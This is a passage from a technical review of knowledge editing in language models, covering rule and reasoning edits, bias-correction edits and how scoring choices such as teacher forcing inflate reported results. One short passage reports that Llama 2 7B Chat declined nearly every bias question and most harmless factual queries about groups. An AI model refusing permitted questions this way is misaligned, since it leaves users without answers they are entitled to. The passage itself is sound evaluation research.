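| Retrieval by BM25 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 |
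| Gold edit in context | 85.6 | 62.4 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

BM25 scored within two points of the gold edit for every model in the table, because the questions share rare words with their principles. SERAC barely helped, and Akyürek and colleagues suspect that its classifier was trained on principles too different from those in the test.

Finding the principle was therefore not the main obstacle. With the gold edit, Flan-T5-XXL's error rate in science fell from 20.2 to 14.4 percent, a reduction of about 29 percent, compared with 95 percent in arithmetic. GPT-4's errors fell by 23 percent in science and 62 percent in arithmetic.

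Faulty questions probably explain little of the remaining error, since the annotators found none in a sample of 100. More likely, a principle supplies only part of what an answer needs. To use the edit about metre sticks, a model must also work out which property of a maple tree is a length. GPT-4 wrote the principles itself, so many of them probably gave it no new information, although it had seen the answers to the original questions first. Its errors more likely come from applying the principles, and repeating them does little to fix that. The models also had to reply with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning.

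Later evidence supports this explanation. Lei, Wu and colleagues (*Reforming the Mechanism*, 2026) compared questions that required a logical inference with questions that only required recalling one of the premises. Accuracy was about 10 percent lower on the inference questions, so a model can have a statement available and still fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

### Editing concepts, common sense and rules

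Methods that edit a model's weights have had similar trouble with general knowledge. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods could change a model's definition of a concept to some extent, but could also distort what the model knew about examples of that concept.

Common sense also fits poorly into triples. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) gives the example of an apple, which may be green, red, yellow or white, so replacing one colour with another would be the wrong kind of edit. The paper adapts MEMIT to change whether a model judges a statement plausible. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) finds such knowledge scattered across attention and feed-forward layers, and proposes selecting the layers to change for each edit.

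*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of rules. Its benchmark, RuleEdit-200, contains 200 deliberately altered rules from mathematics and physics, each given as a formula, a description and a worked instance. One edit changes the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers from √(ab) to √(a + b). The description becomes "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers", and the worked instance gives the geometric mean of 16 and 9 as 5 instead of the true value, 12.

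The team used ROME's tracing technique to find which layers mattered for each form. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, and worked instances on layers 13 to 15. Their method, DMLE, extends MEMIT by making one change to the early layers for the formula and description, and another to the middle layers for the instance. The table shows results for Qwen2 7B. The last two columns show how often the model applied the rule correctly to numbers and how consistently it adopted the rule across all three forms.

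| Method | Reliability | Generality | Applied to numbers | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.3 | 35.2 | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.8 | 51.7 | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| GRACE | 95.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Edit in the prompt | 93.2 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 29.1 |
| All three forms, same layers | 97.2 | 60.3 | 50.6 | 82.5 |
| DMLE | 98.2 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 87.6 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model applied the new rule to numbers only 39.9 percent of the time, even though MEMIT's reliability was 97.8 percent. Putting the rule in the prompt also left about half of the numerical answers wrong. This test is harder than DUNE's because the model has to use a false rule in place of a true one it already knows.

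The table only partly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that DMLE succeeds because it matches forms to layers. The standard methods edited each form separately, whereas DMLE received all three. A version that also received all three but put every change in the same layers (fifth row) reached 82.5 percent for consistency, so most of the improvement on that measure seems to come from giving the editor more forms of the rule. Choosing the layers mattered more for numbers, where it added 14 points. DMLE's reliability was only 54.2 percent on Llama 3 8B, so the method doesn't work equally well on every model.

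### Editing a step of reasoning

A model may learn a rule but draw the wrong inference from it. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a model has learned that a brain aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling. It infers that a patient whose scan shows no bleeding has no aneurysm, even though the scan could show swelling. The team wants to correct the pattern of inference, so that a correction made with a medical example also works for the same pattern in other subjects.

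They tested this with questions in propositional logic, where a model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or undetermined. Each edit used one example of a pattern. Generality is accuracy on other examples of that pattern, and locality is accuracy on other patterns. Training with larger steps improved generality but reduced locality. They also found that editing one pattern disturbed another more when the two relied on more of the same internal connections.

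Their method, REdit, therefore first trains the model to use similar connections for examples of the same pattern and different connections for different patterns. It then applies an ordinary LoRA edit. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 3B on the easiest and hardest of three difficulty levels.

| Method | Easiest: generality | Easiest: locality | Hardest: generality | Hardest: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
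| Unedited model | 60.7 | – | 45.1 | – |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 50.1 | 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 51.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |

REdit's advantage is clear at the easiest level and almost disappears at the hardest, where it beats AlphaEdit by less than a point on generality. Even at the easiest level, a quarter of the answers about the edited pattern were wrong. All the methods did worse on a set of mathematical problems, in which each template counted as a pattern. These results show that an edit can carry over to new cases of the same inference, but the effect is modest and was measured in only one small model.

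Two other methods are meant to make an edited fact usable in reasoning. *CaKE* (2025) trains the model on reasoning tasks built around the new fact, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traces the parts of the model that carry out a chain of reasoning and changes only those. Both deal with facts such as a person's citizenship, but CaKE's approach should also suit a scientific principle, since the training would include cases where the principle applies.

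### What could replace the arithmetic test

DUNE's arithmetic problems are now obsolete as a test of leading models. GPT-4 solved 90 percent of them in 2023 without showing any working, and current models can write out the steps or run a short program. A calculator can multiply any two numbers exactly, so nobody needs to store 54 × 76 as an edit. The model still has to choose the right calculation, but it doesn't learn how to do that from an equation. The problems are still useful for testing small models without tools, such as those in Naganna and colleagues' experiments.

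Research on editing also uses mathematics problems to check edited models for damage. Ren and colleagues, for example, included problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME in their checks. These problems are a kind of locality query, and their difficulty is useful because solving them requires more ability that an edit could damage.

A better arithmetic edit would state a rule that the model can't know or derive. Suppose a shop rounds each line of an invoice up to the next ten cents. For items at $1.12, $2.25 and $0.99, the ordinary total is $4.36, which rounds up to $4.40. The shop's rule gives $1.20 + $2.30 + $1.00 = $4.50. Even with a calculator, the model would have to apply the rule to get this answer. Evaluators could generate new invoices to check that the model isn't copying a stored answer, and use invoices from other shops to test locality.

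An edit of this kind has exact answers, like DUNE's arithmetic, and also tests whether the model can apply a general principle, as DUNE's science questions were meant to. RuleEdit-200 comes close, but its rules contradict formulas the model has already learned, so a low score may partly reflect resistance to a false statement. A shop's rounding rule contradicts no such formula, so a wrong total would be clearer evidence that the model failed to learn or apply the rule.

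## Correcting biased answers

A warning against a stereotype rarely leads to one right answer. One of DUNE's edits warns against assuming that a woman is weaker solely because of her gender, since strength varies among individuals. Its test question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is weaker. A good answer is that nobody can tell, not that the man is weaker, and a model could say so in many ways.

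Men are stronger than women on average, so "the woman" might even be the better guess. The edit introduces a norm that a model shouldn't judge an individual by that average, without denying the average itself. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about a norm. This one also applies to an open-ended range of cases, from arm-wrestling to moving furniture.

### When an edit makes answers more biased

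DUNE's split I comes from *BBQ* (2021), a set of 58,492 questions based on handwritten templates. Each template has an ambiguous version, which leaves out the information needed to answer, and a disambiguated version, which supplies it. The answer options always include "unknown", which is correct for the ambiguous version. Split II comes from BBNLI, the Bias Benchmark for Natural Language Inference.

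Akyürek and colleagues produced edits from ambiguous BBQ questions and used disambiguated ones as locality queries. Their published examples of new bias questions do not offer "unknown" as an option. The table shows the percentage of stereotyped answers in 2023, so lower is better.

| Model | Split I: before editing | Split I: gold edit in context | Split II: before editing | Split II: gold edit in context |
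|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 33.4 | 56.1 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 39.4 | 74.4 | 31.0 | 58.6 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 51.9 | 78.2 | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 59.1 | 74.8 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.1 | 78.6 | 27.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Bard | 50.5 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 5.0 |

Bard followed the edits well. Its starting score was high partly because the team had switched off its safety filters to test whether it would follow the edits alone. On split I, however, every Flan-T5 model gave more stereotyped answers after reading an instruction not to stereotype.

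The most likely explanation is that the models copy from the edit, as with DUNE's arithmetic. In split I, the edit usually mentions the person in the stereotyped answer, such as "the woman", so a model that copies that phrase and ignores "is wrong" gives the biased answer. In split II, the answer is "yes" or "no", which the model can't simply copy, and the two largest Flan-T5 models became much less biased.

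The result for SERAC also fits this explanation. SERAC lowered Flan-T5-XXL's score on split I from 61.1 to 49.4 percent. If it had supplied only gold edits or no edit, the score should have stayed the same or risen. Some of the other edits it retrieved must therefore have made the model less biased, so the increase seems specific to edits that closely match the question.

Copying doesn't explain all the results, because Flan-T5-Base also became more biased on split II, where its score almost doubled. This smaller model may have been influenced by the claim in the edit but not by the statement that the claim was wrong. The larger models seem to handle that negation when the answer is yes or no, but not when the edit contains a name they could give as the answer.

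The lack of an "unknown" option is a weaker explanation. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Zhan and colleagues removed that option from BBQ and tested Mistral 7B on the ambiguous questions. The model gave the stereotyped answer 57.3 percent of the time without a debiasing prompt and 47.0 percent with one. Forcing a choice kept the share near half, but the prompt still lowered it. Model size doesn't explain the increase either. It was 35 points for Flan-T5-Base and 17.5 for Flan-T5-XXL.

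Researchers could test the copying explanation directly by rewording each edit so that it names both people or neither. If copying is the cause, the increase should mostly disappear.

Some edits in split II are also closer to factual corrections. One question is whether a preference for modest clothing makes it impossible for Muslim women to become public figures. The answer is factually "no", and the edit mentions that many such women are public figures. A model can use this fact to answer correctly, whether or not it applies the norm.

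### What a low bias score can hide

DUNE's locality queries for bias, such as the theatre question, have factual answers that involve a group. Akyürek and colleagues found that almost every editing method significantly lowered accuracy on these queries across models. They see this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Llama 2 7B Chat got a bias score close to zero, with or without an edit, by declining nearly every question. It also declined most of the locality queries about race, gender and religion, even when an answer would not have been biased.

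BBQ's own score has a similar weakness. For disambiguated questions, Yang and colleagues give it as

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, and 52 answers match a stereotype while 48 go against one. The score is 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04. A new prompt then leads the model to answer "unknown" to 75 of them. Of the remaining 25 answers, 13 match a stereotype and 12 go against one. The score is still 0.04, although the model can now have at most 25 answers right.

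Something similar happened when Yang and colleagues tried several debiasing prompts. One added a short phrase to cue the model about bias, and another asked it to reason about bias step by step. The table shows percentages, with the bias score on the same scale.

| Model and prompt | Ambiguous: "unknown" (right) | Disambiguated: right | Disambiguated: "unknown" (wrong) | Disambiguated: bias score |
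|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no debiasing | 35.9 | 77.3 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90.0 | 17.1 | 77.1 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | 85.3 | 37.1 | 54.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5, no debiasing | 78.6 | 89.1 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, added phrase | 93.2 | 52.7 | 44.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 98.0 | 71.5 | 26.8 | 1.5 |

With the added phrase, Mistral improved greatly on ambiguous questions and had a lower bias score, but mostly because it answered "unknown" more often to both ambiguous and clear questions. It had given that answer 22 points more often to ambiguous questions than to clear ones. With the phrase, the gap fell to 13 points, so the model had become worse at telling the two apart. Reporting accuracy next to the bias score makes this visible. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) does something similar with F1.

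Sometimes the right answer treats two groups differently because of a fact that isn't in the prompt. For instance, the United States has historically drafted men but not women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each to test this. The right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of each set. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, including BBQ, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones.

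Prompts against bias nearly always made models worse at recognising real differences. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise such differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They have the model first decide whether group membership should matter, then answer the question. The first step has a role comparable to that of SERAC's scope classifier in editing. This method gave the best recognition of differences in 28 of 40 combinations of ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and four sets of questions. However, even when the team supplied the right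 decision for the first step, the final answers sometimes failed to improve or became worse.

These tests also depend on norms. One question asks whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or White Americans among college teachers, and the listed answer is Black Americans. An opponent of affirmative action would consider that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values and advise users to choose the question sets that suit their purpose.

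### Changing the weights

Most weight editors need a specific output instead of a warning. *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of sentences from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes and their opposites. For a pair such as "Arab people are rich" and "Arab people are poor", Llama 2 7B assigned a higher probability to the first, and an edit would raise the probability of the second. This correction is odd because it promotes one sweeping claim about a group in place of another, which shows how hard it is to express a norm as a new answer.

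The table shows the percentage of single edits to Llama 2 7B that passed each test.

| Method | Edited sentence beats the stereotype | Edited sentence beats rewordings of the stereotype | Rewordings of the edited sentence also win | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40.0 | 44.0 | 1.7 | 97.3 |
| MEND | 91.7 | 81.4 | 6.2 | 96.7 |
| ROME | 95.8 | 94.6 | 5.0 | 97.4 |
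| MEMIT | 94.2 | 88.2 | 3.1 | 98.8 |
| SERAC | 99.3 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 99.6 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 |

The fourth column is a strict test, because every rewording must be more probable than every version of the stereotype. Even so, scores below 7 percent suggest that the methods made one sentence more probable but had little effect on other sentences with the same meaning. After hundreds of edits in sequence, success on the edited sentences fell to about 40 percent for every method tested except SERAC. IKE was not tested this way.

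Yan and colleagues also report that the edits reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, another set of paired sentences. After ROME's edits, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence fell from 66.9 to 47.5 percent, close to the ideal of 50. But the model's score on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, fell from 69.1 to 50.1 percent, the level expected from guessing. A model that could no longer tell good sentences from bad ones would score about 50 on both tests. Such a loss of ability could also explain why edits against one kind of bias apparently carried over to another, with about 30 percent success.

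Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, chose a different goal. Instead of making one sentence win, they make the two equally likely. One example compares "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" with the same sentence containing "determined". A third version, with the meaningless word "fish", serves as a check on the model's language. Small editor networks, like those in MEND, learn to produce weight changes that minimise

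KL(P′ₛ ‖ P′ₐ) + KL(P′ₐ ‖ P′ₛ) + λ KL(Pₘ ‖ P′ₘ)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The letters s, a and m stand for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless sentences, and a prime marks the edited model. The first two terms bring the probabilities for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences closer together, and the third keeps those for the meaningless sentence unchanged.

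In Llama 3 8B, BiasEdit reduced the share of gender pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype from 72.3 to 49.2 percent. The older methods in the comparison left it above 65 percent. But BiasEdit also lowered the model's language score by 13.4 points. Before editing, the model preferred a meaningless word such as "fish" to a sensible one in about 4 percent of comparisons, and afterward it did so in about 18 percent. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "little to no impact" on language modelling. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, also fell from 70.0 to 65.2 percent, though two other general tests barely changed.

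A score of 50 percent also doesn't guarantee neutrality, because a model could strongly prefer the stereotype in half the pairs and its opposite in the other half. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with synonyms for the key words, but on gender all four models already scored between 45 and 53 percent before any edit, so there was little measured bias to remove. They also didn't test answers to questions, as DUNE does.

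An independent test gave less encouraging results. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied BiasEdit and three other methods to ten models, each time targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession. They combined the language score L and the stereotype score S into one figure:

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

This combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6 percent of the 160 experiments. For the other three kinds of bias, it worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of comparisons. For example, reducing gender bias could increase religious bias, although the religion results are probably noisy because they rest on only 78 test items.

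BiasEdit was the most successful of the four methods, lowering the stereotype score in 72.5 percent of its runs, but its results also varied the most. Chand and colleagues changed the original test by using pairs of consecutive sentences instead of single ones and always editing the same layer, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported the best layers for each model. The combined score can also rise even when a model loses language ability. This happened with Llama 3 8B and gender, where the original BiasEdit figures give an increase from about 53 to 81.

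Other researchers try to find where a model stores a bias before changing it. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) looks for the neurons that carry stereotypes, using a technique developed for facts. *BiasGym* (2025) first adds a bias to the model to make the responsible components easier to identify. It also warns that removing components may affect other tasks, because the model may use them for other knowledge.

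### Factual edits that increase bias

An ordinary factual edit can also make a model more biased. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, made 3,516 edits to facts about people, such as their gender, citizenship or field of work, and looked for changes in other answers. In one test, GPT-J named the right field of work for 24 percent of the people before any edit. Editing their gender reduced this to 7 percent with MEMIT and 2 percent with MEND. A change of gender is no reason to change someone's field of work, so these are locality failures, but an ordinary locality score would not distinguish them from other errors.

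Three annotators also compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after gender edits and more xenophobia after citizenship edits. An edit that made the physicist Arthur Schawlow female led the model to describe him as "a female cat". Halevy and colleagues point out that transgender women might need this kind of edit to correct what a model says about them.

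Most of the gender edits changed male to female, and most of the citizenship edits changed a European country to one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa, so the comparison can't show whether edits in the other direction would do similar harm. The evidence is also mixed on which groups' facts are harmed most. The paper emphasises lower confidence about Asian and African people, but fine-tuning did most harm to facts about North Americans and Europeans.

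### Editing or alignment training

These results give some support to the view that bias correction belongs to alignment training rather than knowledge editing. In alignment training, developers use many examples and ratings to shape how a model behaves in general. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that debiasing lacks the clear target of a factual edit. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) lists fairness as a future direction and describes the broader focus of fairness as a difficulty for editing methods. GPT-4 also gave few stereotyped answers on DUNE before any edit, probably because OpenAI had already trained it to avoid them.

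In *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for editing on the grounds that methods which aim for equal treatment of whole groups can overwrite true facts about individuals. A model trained to treat men and women as equally likely to be nurses might assign a lower probability to Florence Nightingale being a woman. Their benchmark therefore tests fairness, generalisation and whether such knowledge survives. Their method, FAST, treats each stereotype as a separate piece of knowledge. According to *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), FAST finds the layer that links women more strongly with "nurse" than with "doctor", then adds a small network there to even out the probabilities.

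This reply works for a narrow association, which has a scope that an evaluator can test and, if the method is right, a definite location in the model. It works less well for a general norm. Single edits barely carried over to rewordings, and BiasEdit's editor networks learned from about 3,000 examples, which is close to ordinary training. Adding one sentence to the prompt, without any training, cut Bard's stereotyped answers on split I by more than half. A developer who finds a particular prejudice after release can reasonably try such a sentence first, if they also check factual questions about the same group. The gym edit falls between a narrow association and a general norm. It corrects a single assumption about women, but its reason, that strength varies among individuals, applies to almost any two people.

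## How the scoring method changes the result

Norms are hard to score because people disagree about the right answer, but scores for plain facts can also mislead. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to change 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 8B and scored the edited model in three common ways. Its success rate was 96.2 percent with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier words of each answer. The rate was 84.4 percent when another language model judged the answers, and 78.0 percent when the edited model had to produce the exact expected answer without help.

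### Teacher forcing on a three-word answer

Teacher forcing is normal in training, but in a test it gives the model help that no user could give. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when someone asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and that each word is one token. Suppose also that the edit has failed, and the model's own first choice is "Albert".

| Word | Teacher forcing: words supplied | Model's choice | No help: model's words so far | Model's choice |
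|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Albert | – | Albert |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Albert | Einstein |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Albert Einstein | (stops) |

Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier words before it predicts each next one, so it gets two of the three words in "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" right and scores 67 percent. Predicting "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad" requires no knowledge of the prize. A user would read "Albert Einstein", because in normal use the model generates the answer without being given any of the correct words.

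*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out the difference formally. Let x be the question, y the correct tokens and ŷ the model's choices. At position j, the model picks the token v with the highest probability:

Teacher forcing: ŷⱼ = argmaxᵥ P(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

No help: ŷⱼ = argmaxᵥ P(v | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁)

In the second case, an early mistake affects everything after it. Teacher forcing can raise a model's score even when no edit has been made. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the unedited Llama 3 8B scored 45.7 percent on the new answers with teacher forcing and 18.1 percent without it.

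### QAEdit and four scoring choices

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and three other habits inflate published results. They built a benchmark called QAEdit with 19,249 questions from three sources: 3,610 that people had typed into Google, 11,313 from trivia websites and 4,326 from OpenAI's SimpleQA. GPT-4 reworded each question and marked its subject, which methods such as ROME need. In one item, the edit names Horacio Coppola as the husband of the photographer Grete Stern. The reworded question is about her spouse, and the locality query is about when a clock tower in London was built.

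The team tested each model only on the questions that model had answered wrongly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model and scored the result in two ways.

| Choice | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | An instruction to answer, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own words |
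| Truncation | Output cut to the length of the right answer | Output runs to a natural stop, such as a full stop or a new line |
| Metric | Share of tokens that match | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct or incorrect |

The next table shows average percentages for six editing methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Measure and scoring | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
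| Reliability, usual | 95.6 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| Reliability, realistic | 43.8 | 55.7 | 38.9 |
| Generality, usual | 79.2 | 40.5 | 77.9 |
| Generality, realistic | 40.0 | 28.3 | 35.1 |

The change in scoring accounts for more than fifty points of the difference in reliability, while QAEdit being a little harder than zsRE accounts for only about five. The scoring also changes which method looks best. On QAEdit with Llama 3 8B, it lowered GRACE's reliability from 99.9 to 1.8 percent and ROME's from 98.7 to 69.1 percent.

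### Changing one choice after another

Yang and colleagues tested which choices mattered by varying them separately on 3,000 QAEdit items with Llama 3 8B. Their results can be arranged in rows, each keeping the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains only on the words of the answer.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
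| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Natural stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

GRACE loses most of its score when the prompt includes "Please answer the question", because it applies an edit only when the prompt's internal vector is very similar to the stored one. For the other four methods, letting the model stop on its own lowers the score most, by 25 points on average, and removing teacher forcing lowers it by about 15.

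The size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. When the prompt contained only the question, removing teacher forcing did not lower FT-M's score, but then letting the model end its answer naturally cut it from 100 to 20.2 percent. The ROME and MEMIT scores in the last row are also 12 to 14 points below their full QAEdit results. Random sampling would not explain a gap that large, so another setting probably differed.

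Letting the model stop on its own matters because edited models often give the right answer and then keep writing. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" and added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the output to the length of the right answer hides both faults.

Repeating the right answer is a less serious fault than giving a wrong one. But the judge's instructions listed a repeated answer as an example of an incorrect one, so a model that named Röntgen three times scored the same as one that named Einstein. A user would find the repetition annoying but would still learn the right name. Part of the fall from 96 to 39 percent therefore comes from badly formed answers rather than false ones, and reporting the two kinds separately would help.

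### After 1,000 edits

Realistic scoring of a long series of edits gives much worse results. After 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence, reliability averaged 9.3 percent across all methods and models. FT-M averaged 40.5 percent, while the other methods together averaged below 3 percent. WISE scored 53 to 80 percent under the usual scoring, depending on the model, but only 6 to 20 percent under realistic scoring.

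FT-M did better, keeping 22.9 percent of the edits on Llama 3 8B, but the model then answered only 0.4 percent of the unrelated questions correctly. Making edits in batches did not solve the problem. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30 percent on Llama 3 8B. In a shorter test with five batches of 20, MEMIT's later batches damaged the earlier edits and took effect less often.

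Yang and colleagues did not test methods that put the edit in the prompt, and they accept that such methods may answer questions better. Ren and colleagues, who also scored free text, found that retrieval performed far better over a long series of edits. The low averages are therefore evidence against these ways of storing an edit in or beside the weights, but we can conclude little from them about editing in DUNE's broader sense.

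### The same fact as a choice or a statement

Even a realistic score tests only one form of question. Gu and colleagues also gave their edited models a choice between the old answer and the new one. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 79.4 percent of the time, which is close to its exact-match score. The model edited with RLEdit, a newer weight editor, produced the new answer exactly for 72.5 percent of the edits but chose it only 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for the unedited model. The paper calls this "surface compliance", meaning that the model repeats the new answer but retains the old one.

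Damage to the model could produce the same result. When the options included "uncertain", the model edited with RLEdit chose it much more often than the unedited model did, so it may have become worse at questions of this type. The order of the options is a less likely cause, because reversing it changed the unedited model's choices by no more than about two percentage points, although an edited model might be more sensitive to order.

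Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, turned edits into statements for the model to label true or false. One edit, for example, changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B gave the exact new answer in 93.4 percent of cases but labelled the matching statement true in only 37.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. But the right answer in this test is always "true", so a model that generally tends to answer "false" would score badly whatever it had learned.

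They also ended the prompt with "is not" instead of "is". Llama 3 8B, edited with MEMIT, still produced the new answer for 69.4 percent of CounterFact edits. They infer that the edit links the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" and largely ignores the words between them. This is weaker evidence than the true-or-false test, because unedited language models can also handle negation badly, and "not English" is a natural description of a French actress.

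### Locality measured against answers the model never gave

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues, largely the same team, examined locality. They sampled 2,000 locality queries from zsRE and put them to Llama 3 8B before any edit. GPT-5-nano, which they used as a judge, rated only about 33 percent of the model's answers as agreeing with the dataset, compared with 51 percent for CounterFact.

Locality is meant to compare the edited model with the unedited one, and *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* defines it that way too. The usual scores instead compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's. For two thirds of the zsRE sample, the unedited model never gave the dataset's answer, so the scores cannot show whether the edit preserved what the model originally said.

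Teacher forcing hides the mismatch, since the unedited model scored 40.6 percent on queries it had answered correctly and 37.6 percent on the rest, so the score hardly depends on what the model knows. Once the software has supplied "Massachusetts", for example, "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was. Exact matching is too strict, because it would count "MIT" as wrong. The model's answers matched the dataset's wording on only 0.5 percent of the zsRE queries it had answered correctly.

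CounterFact's locality score asks only whether the old object is still more probable than the new one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) had already pointed out that this misses changes to every other possible answer, and proposed comparing the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the edit. Liu and colleagues use the same comparison as their baseline. If P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit and P′(w) its probability afterwards, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

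KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / P′(w)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

In this example, two hypothetical editors, A and B, have each made the CounterFact edit that changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The locality query is about Robert Millikan's field, and is limited to three possible answers to keep the arithmetic short.

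| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| After editor A | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| After editor B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

For editor B, the calculation is

0.60 ln(0.60 / 0.45) + 0.30 ln(0.30 / 0.15) + 0.10 ln(0.10 / 0.40) ≈ 0.173 + 0.208 − 0.139 = 0.242

Both editors pass the usual test because physics is still more probable than medicine, but B has disturbed the model about sixty times as much as A, as measured by the divergence. Liu and colleagues add a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of the k most probable tokens that stay in the top k after the edit. With k = 2, editor A scores 100 percent and editor B scores 50 percent, because medicine has replaced chemistry in second place.

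They then checked the measures against λ, which sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts. The table shows results for 2,000 CounterFact edits made all at once to Llama 3 8B.

| λ | Old object beats new (%) | Exact match with dataset (%) | KL divergence | Same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 21.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 22.2 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 23.4 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
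| 150 | 87.1 | 23.0 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting of 15,000, the model's most probable next token changed for almost a quarter of the locality queries, but the first score fell by less than two points and the second rose. An evaluator who relied on either score would conclude that the edits had done almost no harm.

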